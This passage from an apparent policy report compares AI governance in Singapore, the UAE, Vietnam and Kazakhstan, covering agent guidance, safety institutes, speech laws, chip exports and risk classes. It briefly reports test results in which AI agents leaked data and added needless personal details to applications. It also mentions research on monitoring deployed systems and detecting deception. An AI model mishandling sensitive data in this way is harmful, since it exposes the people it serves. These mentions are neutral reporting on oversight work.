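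The bank then has to check that the employees who approve payments are actually reviewing them. IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. An employee who approves 30 payments in five minutes, or one every ten seconds, is probably not reading them. If nobody is available to approve a payment, the system should refuse it.

Before launch, the bank tests whether the agent completes the whole task correctly, follows the approval rules and copes with errors. IMDA recommends repeating tests many times, because an agent may handle the same invoice differently on different runs. If the agent makes a serious mistake with probability *p* on each invoice, and the tests are independent, then

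chance of seeing at least one mistake in *n* tests = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent makes one mistake per 1,000 invoices, 100 tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, while 3,000 tests have about a 95 per cent chance. At 200 invoices a day, the wholesaler would see one about every five days. The bank should also start with a few experienced customers, keep records that nobody can delete and be able to stop the agent at once.

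Finally, the bank tells the wholesaler that it is dealing with an agent, what the agent may do, how it uses data and whom to call when something goes wrong. The wholesaler's staff need training to spot the agent's typical errors, and they should be able to pay invoices themselves when it is unavailable.

IMDA's advice is practical, but it does not settle who loses the money when the agent pays a false invoice. It tells companies to divide responsibility in their contracts, and a small wholesaler has little power to negotiate with a bank. IMDA's own banking example is also more cautious than this one. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, and people make every decision. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial companies proposed safeguards for agents that go further and carry out financial tasks, according to Rahmat Lim &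 Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

### The AI safety institute

Singapore's AI safety institute is part of an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA sets policy and represents the institute abroad. Singapore AISI's *About Us* lists the centre's funding as S$50 million from October 2022, but this also pays for research on other trust technologies. The page gives no separate budget or staff number for the institute, only the centre's aim of training 100 researchers.

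Singapore's AI safety institute tests models with other countries' institutes and concentrates on agents and on languages other than English. This focus is sensible for a small institute in a country with four official languages, since American developers test most thoroughly in English. In a joint exercise to test agents with eight partners, including Japan, France and Kenya, Singapore led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests.

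UK AISI reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tests. The two models' best results in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent, whereas the best results in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe as an agent.

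Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart found a related problem when they tested agents on 12 everyday office and customer service tasks. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle sensitive data along the way, which a company would miss if it checked only the finished work.

Singapore has also published faults in a tool it was considering for its own services. Google and three government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and IMDA reports that it often included personal details the application did not need. Publishing this is a good sign of openness, although the fault appeared in a trial the government chose to run, not in a service people already relied on.

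The institute describes its work as testing, research and partnerships, and it cannot block a model. If it found that a popular model leaked customer data, it could publish the result or warn IMDA. Only another authority, using another law, could order a company to act.

Singapore is also trying to make testing by private companies more reliable. In May 2026 Teo announced an accreditation programme for outside testers, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) calls the first in Asia. Accreditation helps customers choose a competent tester but does not require developers to hire one.

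### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research should do next. They included people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The result, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, appeared in May and divides the work into three areas:

- assessing risk, which means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause
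- building systems that do what their designers intend
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and intervening when they misbehave

The participants argued that rivals can gain from sharing some of this research, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. For example, a better method for detecting deception could help both American and Chinese developers without revealing how to build a stronger model.

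Singapore is a convenient host for such meetings because it has close ties with both the United States and China. American researchers can travel there without appearing to endorse a Chinese initiative, and Chinese researchers may find it easier to enter than the United States. Beijing has invited Singapore to join its World AI Cooperation Organisation. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that Singapore was still considering the invitation in September. It also reports that ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that Singapore will chair in 2027, has no common position on that organisation or on the American-led Pax Silica coalition.

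The Consensus binds nobody, and agreeing on research topics is much easier than agreeing to limit a model. Washington and Beijing have had their own official dialogue on AI since September 2026, so they need Singapore less for government talks than for meetings between scientists. Such meetings can be useful because an official agreement would need verification methods that both sides trust. The exchange continued with Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

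### Binding orders about speech

The main speech law is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019. A minister can use it when a false statement of fact has reached at least one internet user in Singapore and the minister believes action is in the public interest, which under the Act includes public confidence in the government's work. Usually the minister orders the author to leave the statement online and add a correction. The minister can also order the statement's removal, and the government can have internet providers block a website that disobeys. An office within IMDA, the agency that writes the voluntary AI frameworks, administers the orders.

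Someone who objects must first ask the minister to change or cancel the order. They can then appeal to the High Court, which can set the order aside if the statement was true, was an opinion or never reached people in Singapore, or if compliance is technically impossible. The court cannot allow this kind of appeal only because it disagrees with the minister about the public interest. The order normally stays in force until the challenge is decided.

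In December 2019 Josephine Teo, then manpower minister and now digital minister, ordered the Singapore Democratic Party, a small opposition party, to correct claims that skilled local workers were losing their jobs in growing numbers. The party lost in the High Court. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside one part of the orders and upheld the rest. The courts therefore do check whether a statement is false, but slowly. The dispute lasted nearly two years, and a general election took place during that time.

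During an election, senior civil servants take over the ministers' powers under the Act. In the 2020 campaign they ordered several outlets, including the state-owned broadcaster CNA, to correct reports of remarks by the same party's chairman. Foreign publishers have received orders too. In 2023 the government blocked East Asia Forum, a website at the Australian National University, after it did not fully comply with an order about an article on Singapore's political scandals.

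These orders concerned articles and posts written by people. But the law covers any false statement that reaches even one user, so its wording seems broad enough to include a chatbot's answer.

A 2024 law deals directly with AI. It bans publishing election advertising that uses a realistic fake of a candidate saying or doing something they did not, from the day the government calls an election until the polls close. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. A candidate can report a fake to the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, and that official can order people or platforms to take it down. Candidates who knowingly make a false report can lose their seats. Anyone who disputes an order could ask a court to review it, but the 2025 campaign lasted only nine days, so a ruling might come after the vote.

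Other laws deal with crime and personal harm. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonated government officials. In November parliament passed a law to create an online safety commission, which can order platforms to remove material such as intimate images when a victim asks. People who object to its decisions can ask the commission to reconsider and then appeal to a panel.

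The difference in legal force is easiest to see side by side:

| Instrument | Who decides | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework for agents, 2026 | Each company | No penalty under the framework |
| MAS guidelines on AI, 2026 | Each institution, under MAS supervision | MAS may judge the institution to be riskier |
| Law on online falsehoods, 2019 | A minister | Up to S$20,000 and 12 months in prison for a person, or S$500,000 for a company |
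| Ban on election deepfakes, 2024 | The Returning Officer | Up to S$1,000 and 12 months in prison, or S$1 million for a social media company |
| Police order to Meta on scams, 2025 | The police | Up to S$1 million |

Singapore's mix of voluntary AI guidance and binding speech law fits the expectation that governments of this kind will be strictest about speech. But Singapore is much less restrictive than China. It does not make developers test a chatbot's political answers before release, and its residents can use American and Chinese models. Some of the binding rules also protect people from fraud and abuse. Singapore's small market could also explain why it regulates AI models lightly, since a country that makes up a tiny share of a developer's sales cannot easily dictate how the model is built.

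### Expertise, speed and trust

Supporters of Singapore's approach can point to the agent framework. Officials published it when few governments had written anything so detailed, and revised it within months as companies reported problems. A law on the same subject would probably have taken years to pass and might have been out of date when it took effect. Voluntary advice also works better where companies expect to deal with the same officials for decades, because a company that ignores the advice could lose those officials' goodwill.

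International surveys regularly find that most Singaporeans trust their government, which makes them more willing to use a public chatbot or share health data. But that trust suffered when the government broke a promise about TraceTogether, its Covid contact-tracing programme. In 2020 ministers said the programme's data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, in answer to a question in parliament, the government admitted that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, it passed a law within weeks that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

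The case provides evidence for both sides. A legislator's question revealed an embarrassing fact, and the government changed the rules. But it decided for itself how much to change them, and the police kept some access.

Critics, including Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists, object that the falsehoods law lets ministers judge statements about their own policies. Those statements can include warnings about the safety of government AI systems. If an engineer's post misstates how many poor families a government AI system has wrongly refused benefits, a minister can order a correction that carries the government's account. The public may get a more accurate number, but other engineers may decide that speaking up is not worth the risk, especially when only the government has the data.

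Outsiders have few ways to get that data. Singapore has no freedom of information law, the state owns the main broadcaster, and the publisher of The Straits Times receives government funding. The country does have some independent checks. The Auditor-General publishes a yearly report on mistakes in government agencies, including weak controls on computer systems, and opposition parties can question ministers in parliament, though they hold few seats. If an audit of a major government AI system led officials to withdraw it, that would be good evidence that these checks work for AI too.

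### Features that small democracies share

Much of Singapore's AI policy comes from being small and rich, and would probably survive a change of government. Like Singapore, New Zealand has no general AI law, relies on voluntary guidance for businesses and concentrates on using AI that others have built. Switzerland decided in 2025 to adapt its existing laws by sector instead of copying the European Union's AI Act, and it also offers itself, as Singapore does, as neutral ground for international talks. Small countries with few AI specialists have good reason to share testing, as Singapore does with its partners.

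Unlike Singapore, neither New Zealand nor Switzerland lets a minister order an opposition party to correct a statement about the minister's own policies. Their citizens also have more ways to resist a decision about AI than Singaporeans do. In Switzerland, citizens can force a national vote on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

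## United Arab Emirates: the state as owner, customer and regulator of AI

The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to do half of its government's work by the spring of 2028 and is building one of the largest data centre projects outside the United States. A few members of Abu Dhabi's ruling family lead most of this effort. They set policy, control the main AI company and the largest investment funds, and oversee the departments that buy AI. The strongest outside check on them is the American government, which mainly wants to keep advanced chips away from China.

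### Prosperity, security and oil money

The federation's president has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil, and the ruler of Dubai serves as prime minister. A selected group of citizens elects half of the Federal National Council's 40 members, and the council can give advice but cannot block laws.

About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, who come for wages and safety and can rarely become citizens. Citizens can expect free schooling and healthcare, help with housing, and often a secure public job. The rulers also base their legitimacy on family history and the founding of the state. They allow very little political activity. In 2011 more than 100 Emiratis petitioned for an elected parliament with real powers. Two years later a court convicted 69 government critics in a mass trial.

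Oil money pays for much of the UAE's AI investment, and nobody knows how long the world will keep buying as much oil. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes "enormous bets" on AI to diversify the economy. A country with plenty of energy can sell it abroad as fuel, or use it at home to run computers and sell what they produce. In October, Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Emirati AI group G42, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

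The country also left OPEC, the oil exporters' group, after nearly 60 years. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) connects the exit with the UAE's turn to technology, but leaving also lets the UAE sell more oil while demand lasts, because OPEC limits how much its members pump. For now, the UAE is developing AI alongside its oil business and partly within it. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC expects AI to cut the time needed to prepare some field development plans from months to hours, with experts still making the key decisions.

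### The same people in several roles

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed is the president's brother and the national security adviser. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another brother, is a vice president. Between them they have led four of the seven main bodies in Emirati AI:

| Body | What it does | Who leads or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Sets AI policy for Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Tahnoun, its first chairman |
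| G42 | Builds data centres and sells AI services | Sheikh Tahnoun |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies and infrastructure | Sheikh Tahnoun, its first chairman |
| Mubadala | Invests Abu Dhabi's wealth | Sheikh Mansour, appointed chairman in 2023 |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Develops the Falcon language models | A research council of the Abu Dhabi government |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | Trains researchers and builds models | A board under Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who also runs Mubadala |
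| Federal minister of state for AI | Promotes and coordinates AI across the federation | Omar Al Olama, appointed in 2017 |

Abu Dhabi's ruler set up the AI council in January 2024. Xiao was among its first members, so the head of the largest Emirati AI company helped make the policy that applied to his company. The council launched MGX two months later, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners.

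The security adviser, who is the president's brother, controls G42 and has chaired MGX, a fund that has bought a stake in OpenAI. A ministry that rents computing power from G42 to run an OpenAI model is therefore using two suppliers connected to him. The ministry might still choose both because they are the best available, but an official who preferred another supplier would have to turn down a company that the president's brother controls.

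TII is the best-known Emirati developer. Its largest early model, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023 with open weights. TII trained its 180 billion parameters on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly more than the estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2, but far below the largest Chinese training runs. The Falcon models of the next two years were much smaller. In September 2025 the AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Emirati developers can evidently do good work with other people's models, but they are not near the frontier. The country matters to frontier AI mostly because of the computers it plans to host.

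### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion.

Little, if any, of this is running yet. The builders expected the first 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of Stargate UAE, to start in 2026. But in late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that progress on the first phase was still unclear. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW for 2026. The 200 MW figure is more believable because Reuters and the Emirati ambassador in Washington also gave it.

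The chips have started to arrive. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The ambassador announced the first delivery in May 2026 without saying how many chips it contained. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) puts the full site's capacity at 2.5 million processors. If that needs all 5 GW, each chip takes

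5 × 10⁹ watts ÷ (2.5 × 10⁶ chips) = 2,000 watts

including its share of cooling and other equipment. The 35,000 chips would then use about 70 MW, roughly a third of the first 200 MW. Filling all 200 MW would take about 100,000 chips.

A cluster of that size could train a frontier model. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute threshold in China's draft export controls, in about 12 days. The partners may instead use the cluster mainly to answer customers' questions. Either way, one of the world's most capable AI systems could soon be running in the UAE, whose government has no frontier developer of its own but could cut off the system's electricity.

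Electricity is the strongest part of the Emirati offer. A 1 GW cluster at full load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, almost three times what all the country's data centres used in 2025. The full campus would need about 44 TWh a year, equal to a quarter of the 173 TWh the country now consumes. State companies are therefore building a $6.1 billion project that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027. They are also building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres. The National notes that state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, while an American developer may wait years for a grid connection.

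The war with Iran began in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. An Iranian military video in April named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

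Six people told Reuters in September that the government was changing the plan. The first phase would continue with better protection, but the remaining capacity would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, missile and drone interceptors, and rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was keeping the details under review.

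Spreading out the data centres makes them harder to destroy in one attack but more expensive, since each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Large training runs also work best when the chips are close together. The damage to the country's reputation may be harder to repair. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. An attack on a data centre breaks the rulers' promises of both prosperity and security.

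### Half of the government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the federal Cabinet announced that AI agents would handle half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said he would judge departments by speed of adoption, quality of work and mastery of AI, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). Sheikh Mansour oversees the project, and Mohammed Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, leads the task force.

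The target could mean several things. Suppose a ministry offers 40 services, and the ten simplest, such as renewing a permit, account for 80 per cent of requests. If agents take over those ten, they handle most of the requests but only a quarter of the services. If they take over 20 rarely used services instead, the ministry meets a target of half its services, but most people notice no change. It is also unclear how much an agent must do by itself. Mohamed Roushdy, the head of technology at an Emirati finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He expects trust and accountability to limit fully autonomous decisions in complex cases.

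Officials have sent mixed signals about how much humans will be involved in what AI agents do. In *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, Mondal quotes the prime minister describing models that can carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". By August, the slogan at a workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The second description is safer and probably better reflects what civil servants can deliver by 2028.

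Some agents are already in use. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* reports that the government introduced early ones for public services at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the platform's first 17 partners. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported their arrival on 27 November, seven months into the two-year period. A shared platform is sensible because a ministry that builds its own system may repeat a mistake another has already corrected, but a fault in the platform could affect many ministries at once.

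The plan also gives the UAE more reason to worry about layoffs. Most workers are foreigners, but most Emiratis who work have public jobs, and the government is deploying the agents in the public sector. The prime minister has promised AI training for every federal employee, but that promise doesn't cover foreign clerks at private companies.

The Cabinet has named the people who must meet the target, but it is much less clear who must correct an agent's mistakes. An agent might refuse to renew a restaurant owner's licence because it has confused her with someone who has unpaid fines. The ministry should be responsible, since it made the decision. But it may blame the company that built the agent, which may blame the model's developer or the fines database. If the owner is a foreigner, her right to live in the country may depend on her business, so she needs an answer within days and has good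 reason not to complain.

The 2021 data protection law would not much help someone whose request a government AI agent refuses. It gives people a right to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but exempts government data and the government bodies that hold it. The person could complain to the ministry or go to court, although many judges are foreigners on renewable contracts, which weakens their independence from the government. A simple improvement would be to let anyone whose request is refused by an agent ask for a named official to review the decision within a fixed time.

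### Using AI to draft law

In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. Its system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. It would also track each law's effects and suggest changes. The prime minister said this could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. The Cabinet also decided that a national AI system would join its meetings as an advisory member from January 2026.

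AI could do some of this work well, such as searching thousands of laws for a repealed clause that another law still cites, and a lawyer can check the result in minutes. Letting a model propose what the law should be is much riskier. It may predict that shorter notice periods for tenants would raise investment, but somebody has to decide whether that is worth the harm to the tenants. In a parliamentary system, opposition members and newspapers would attack a bad proposal before it became law. In the UAE, the Cabinet and the rulers decide, with advice from the Federal National Council, so fewer people would challenge a persuasive but mistaken proposal.

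Abu Dhabi's own project is more modest and has begun. On 2 November 2026 the emirate and OpenAI announced "Machine-Readable Government", which converts some regulations and procedures into a form that AI systems can process. UA.News' Chinese edition reports that a first pilot is running on food imports. Even this conversion involves making law. If a regulation requires importers to keep fish "suitably chilled", an inspector can interpret the phrase, but software needs a number, and whoever enters 4 degrees instead of 5 changes the rule for every importer. Publishing the machine version next to the original would let importers find such changes. The pilot could also make decisions more consistent, because inspectors may disagree about what "suitably" means.

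### Safety frameworks, general law and testing

In March 2025, METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 developers that had published frontier safety policies. G42 was the only one from the five countries. G42 and TII had both committed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish such a policy before the next summit, in February 2025. G42 published its policy a few days before that summit. TII was not on METR's list a month later, although it had published the weights of its Falcon models.

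G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French organisation. It works in three steps:

1. G42 sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The first two concern help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions.
2. It tests models for these capabilities throughout their development and use.
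3. It chooses one of four levels of protection against misuse and one of four against theft. A model at the lowest security level might be suitable for open release. One at the third level needs encryption and the agreement of several people before anyone can reach the weights.

This design is reasonable and covers dangers that China's filing test barely measures. It gives less attention to loss of control because autonomous operation is not yet one of the thresholds.

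The framework's main weakness is enforcement. *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), a state news agency report in Aletihad, mentions "independent governance mechanisms" and external oversight. But the board that supervises the framework consists of four company officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. They can be independent of a product team, but they still work for a company that Sheikh Tahnoun controls. Outside reviewers can help only if G42 gives them enough access and lets them publish their findings.

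*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. But the UAE has passed no general AI law that would make G42's framework binding, so the company can change it at will.

The country's general laws are stricter about speech than about AI. The cybercrime law of 2021 punishes spreading false news or rumours online with at least a year in prison, and at least two if the material stirs up public opinion against the authorities. An engineer who posts that a ministry's AI agent wrongly rejects applications would risk prison if the claim turned out to be false. News outlets are unlikely to publish the claim for her, since many belong to the state or the ruling families. Sheikh Mansour, who oversees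 the plan for government agents, owns the media company that publishes The National.

The government has a stronger institution for cybersecurity, the UAE Cyber Security Council. Its head, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November that operators must protect data centres "from the first design drawing". Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports that he extended this to substations, undersea cables and every supplier with remote access. These measures protect AI systems from attackers but do not establish whether the models are safe, which is the job of an AI safety institute. The UAE was not among the founding members of the international network of such institutes in November 2024, and no Emirati public body is widely known for publishing independent tests of frontier models.

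### American conditions on chips and investment

G42 once did much of its AI research with Chinese companies, and Chinese equipment filled its data centres. In late 2023 Xiao said the company would move away from these partners, partly because American AI was ahead, according to Fortune (2023). That October, the United States had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to parts of the Middle East. American officials feared that China could use the region to get chips that American companies could not ship to it directly, ThePrint reported.

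Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, prepared with the US and UAE governments, in which they promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. The companies did not publish the full text, so outsiders cannot check how much of it deals with misuse.

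The conditions have since become more formal. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in exchange for access to Nvidia's chips. When the US approved the chips in November 2025, it also required G42 to keep them in a secure "Regulated Technology Environment". In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) describes the approval as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy", which uses access to computing power to win allies.

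A US rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 exempted a short list of buyers from individual export licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. Every other buyer in the country still needs a licence. For G42 and Core42, the exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again.

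The conditions do more to prevent leakage to China than misuse in the UAE:

| Condition | Protection against leakage to China | Protection against misuse in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting AI ties with China | Strong, if G42 keeps its promise | None |
| Secure environment for the chips | Strong, because it controls who can reach them | Possibly some, if anyone reviews what users do |
| Short list of approved buyers | Strong | Weak, since every government agency is on it |
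| Limits on who may use the chips, and for what | Direct, but narrow for training AI models | Limited to extreme uses, such as weapons of mass destruction |
| Microsoft's assurance agreement | Probably strong | Unknown, because the text is not public |

The protection against China also has a gap. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that exporters still need a licence if they know the chips will train models for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That left room to rent computing power to Chinese companies for ordinary purposes, which Il Foglio says critics feared. The American rule of 19 November 2026 appears to close much of this gap, because it covers data centres anywhere outside the United States.

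Misuse of AI at home is a realistic concern. Zhang named the UAE alongside China as a state where surveillance creates demand for AI. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool for the UAE government. Its makers denied this. Company records later showed G42 as the app's registered owner.

None of the published American conditions would clearly stop an Emirati security agency from using licensed chips to identify anonymous critics. Under the July rule, the Emirati government, including the Ministry of Defence, can now receive many items in the "crime control" category without individual licences, although the United States restricts that category partly to protect human rights. Generous terms were always likely because the UAE fought beside the United States against Iran, but these terms fit a policy about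 China much better than one about safety.

Some members of Congress also question whether the American check is independent. Shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company belonging largely to the Trump family, according to Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Democrats raised the purchase at a hearing in February 2026. The Next Web reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion that chips were traded for the purchase, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The timing does not prove that the purchase affected the chip decisions, but it makes it harder to trust export controls that depend on officials' judgement of the national interest.

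### One owner, one regulator

Unified control lets the rulers pay for a power station, a data centre and its chips without persuading a parliament or impatient shareholders, and wait years for a return. They could also respond quickly to the Iranian attacks, because the same man handles national security and controls the company building the campus. In many countries, a ministry, a grid operator, the army and a private developer would have spent months negotiating who should pay for air defences.

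Responsibility is also clear in one sense. If Stargate UAE is late or the government's AI agents fail, everyone knows whose projects they are. A department that hides a fault from the public may still report it to Sheikh Mansour, who has the authority to fix it the same day.

Faults are harder to deal with when they would embarrass the people at the top. Suppose G42 runs an agent that handles health records for several ministries, and an engineer finds that it sometimes shows one patient's file to another. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, which could lose the contract. As security adviser, he may prefer to keep the weakness secret. He was also appointed to lead the council that sets AI policy in Abu Dhabi. He may well order an immediate repair, because he wants the system to work. But the patients depend on his choice, and nobody else is in a good position to tell them that their records leaked,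 partly because the federal audit body reports to the president, who is his brother.

A separate evaluator with its own budget and the right to publish would reduce this conflict without slowing construction much. It might also help sell AI services abroad, because a foreign hospital or ministry has little reason to trust a safety report from a company that belongs to another country's security chief.

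Washington may accidentally create a partial substitute. If G42 becomes an American company to keep its chips, American courts and regulators would gain some power over it, depending on its ownership structure. A court might then be able to make G42 hand over documents about a failure that no Emirati newspaper could safely investigate.

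## Vietnam and Kazakhstan: general AI laws without frontier developers

Vietnam and Kazakhstan each have a general law on AI, which China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do not. Kazakhstan's took effect on 18 January 2026 and Vietnam's on 1 March. Neither country has a developer near the frontier, so both depend on foreign companies for the most capable models. The laws give officials real power over the banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI within their borders, but much less over the foreign companies that build the models.

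### Why importers passed general laws

China regulates AI through separate rules that grew out of its existing controls on online services. A general law might also have slowed Chinese developers competing with American ones. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which have general AI laws, had fewer rules to build on and no frontier companies to protect. They could also borrow from the European Union's AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam took many of its concepts from the EU, and the lawyers Zhanysbayeva and Ryzhkina call the EU Act a partial foundation for the Kazakh draft.

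Both governments also wanted growth. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology* reports that Vietnamese companies lacked a stable legal basis for investing in AI, and that the old rules dealt poorly with liability and dependence on foreign technology. The law also serves Communist Party chief To Lam's plan to make Vietnam a high-income country by 2045. Kazakhstan's AI law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names the development and wider use of AI as the goals of regulation.

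Vietnam and Kazakhstan may have hoped that written rules would reassure foreign companies. Singapore and the UAE are richer and already attract large technology investments without a general law. They also import models, so importing models cannot fully explain why Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general laws.

### Vietnam's three classes of risk

Vietnam's law puts most duties on the provider, the company that offers an AI system under its own name, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. Providers classify their own systems. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, sets out three classes:

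| Class | What the system could do | Provider's duties before release | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Significantly harm life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Classify it, notify the ministry and complete a conformity assessment | Regular inspections |
| Medium | Confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Classify it and notify the ministry | Reports, random inspections or independent assessments |
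| Low | None of the above | Classify it | Checks after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires |

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An outside organisation must assess some systems, but providers can assess the rest themselves. Providers must also mark AI-generated images, sound and video in machine-readable form, and deployers must visibly label realistic fakes.

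The definition of high risk is broad, but the prime minister's list of high-risk systems is narrow. The list took effect on 15 August 2026 and has 46 entries, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ’high-risk’ AI systems* (2026). Mondaq's *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only systems on the list have to meet the high-risk requirements, and that 31 of the entries concern transport.

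Government Decree No. 142 narrows the class further. Dang and Le's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* explains that the decree generally excludes systems whose decisions a person reviews substantively and independently before they take effect. This exclusion rewards companies for keeping people in charge, but it also gives a bank a reason to claim that its loan officers review every decision, even if they almost always accept the software's answer.

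Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads AI regulation and is also responsible for developing the industry. The AI law allows administrative penalties and criminal prosecution but leaves the government to set the fines. A decree of August 2026 sets penalties under the data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. These laws can apply to AI companies, but they do not cover every breach of the AI law.

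The rules on compensation are stronger. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The victim therefore does not have to find out which company was at fault.

Systems already in use when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The regulator can suspend these systems before then if they threaten serious harm.

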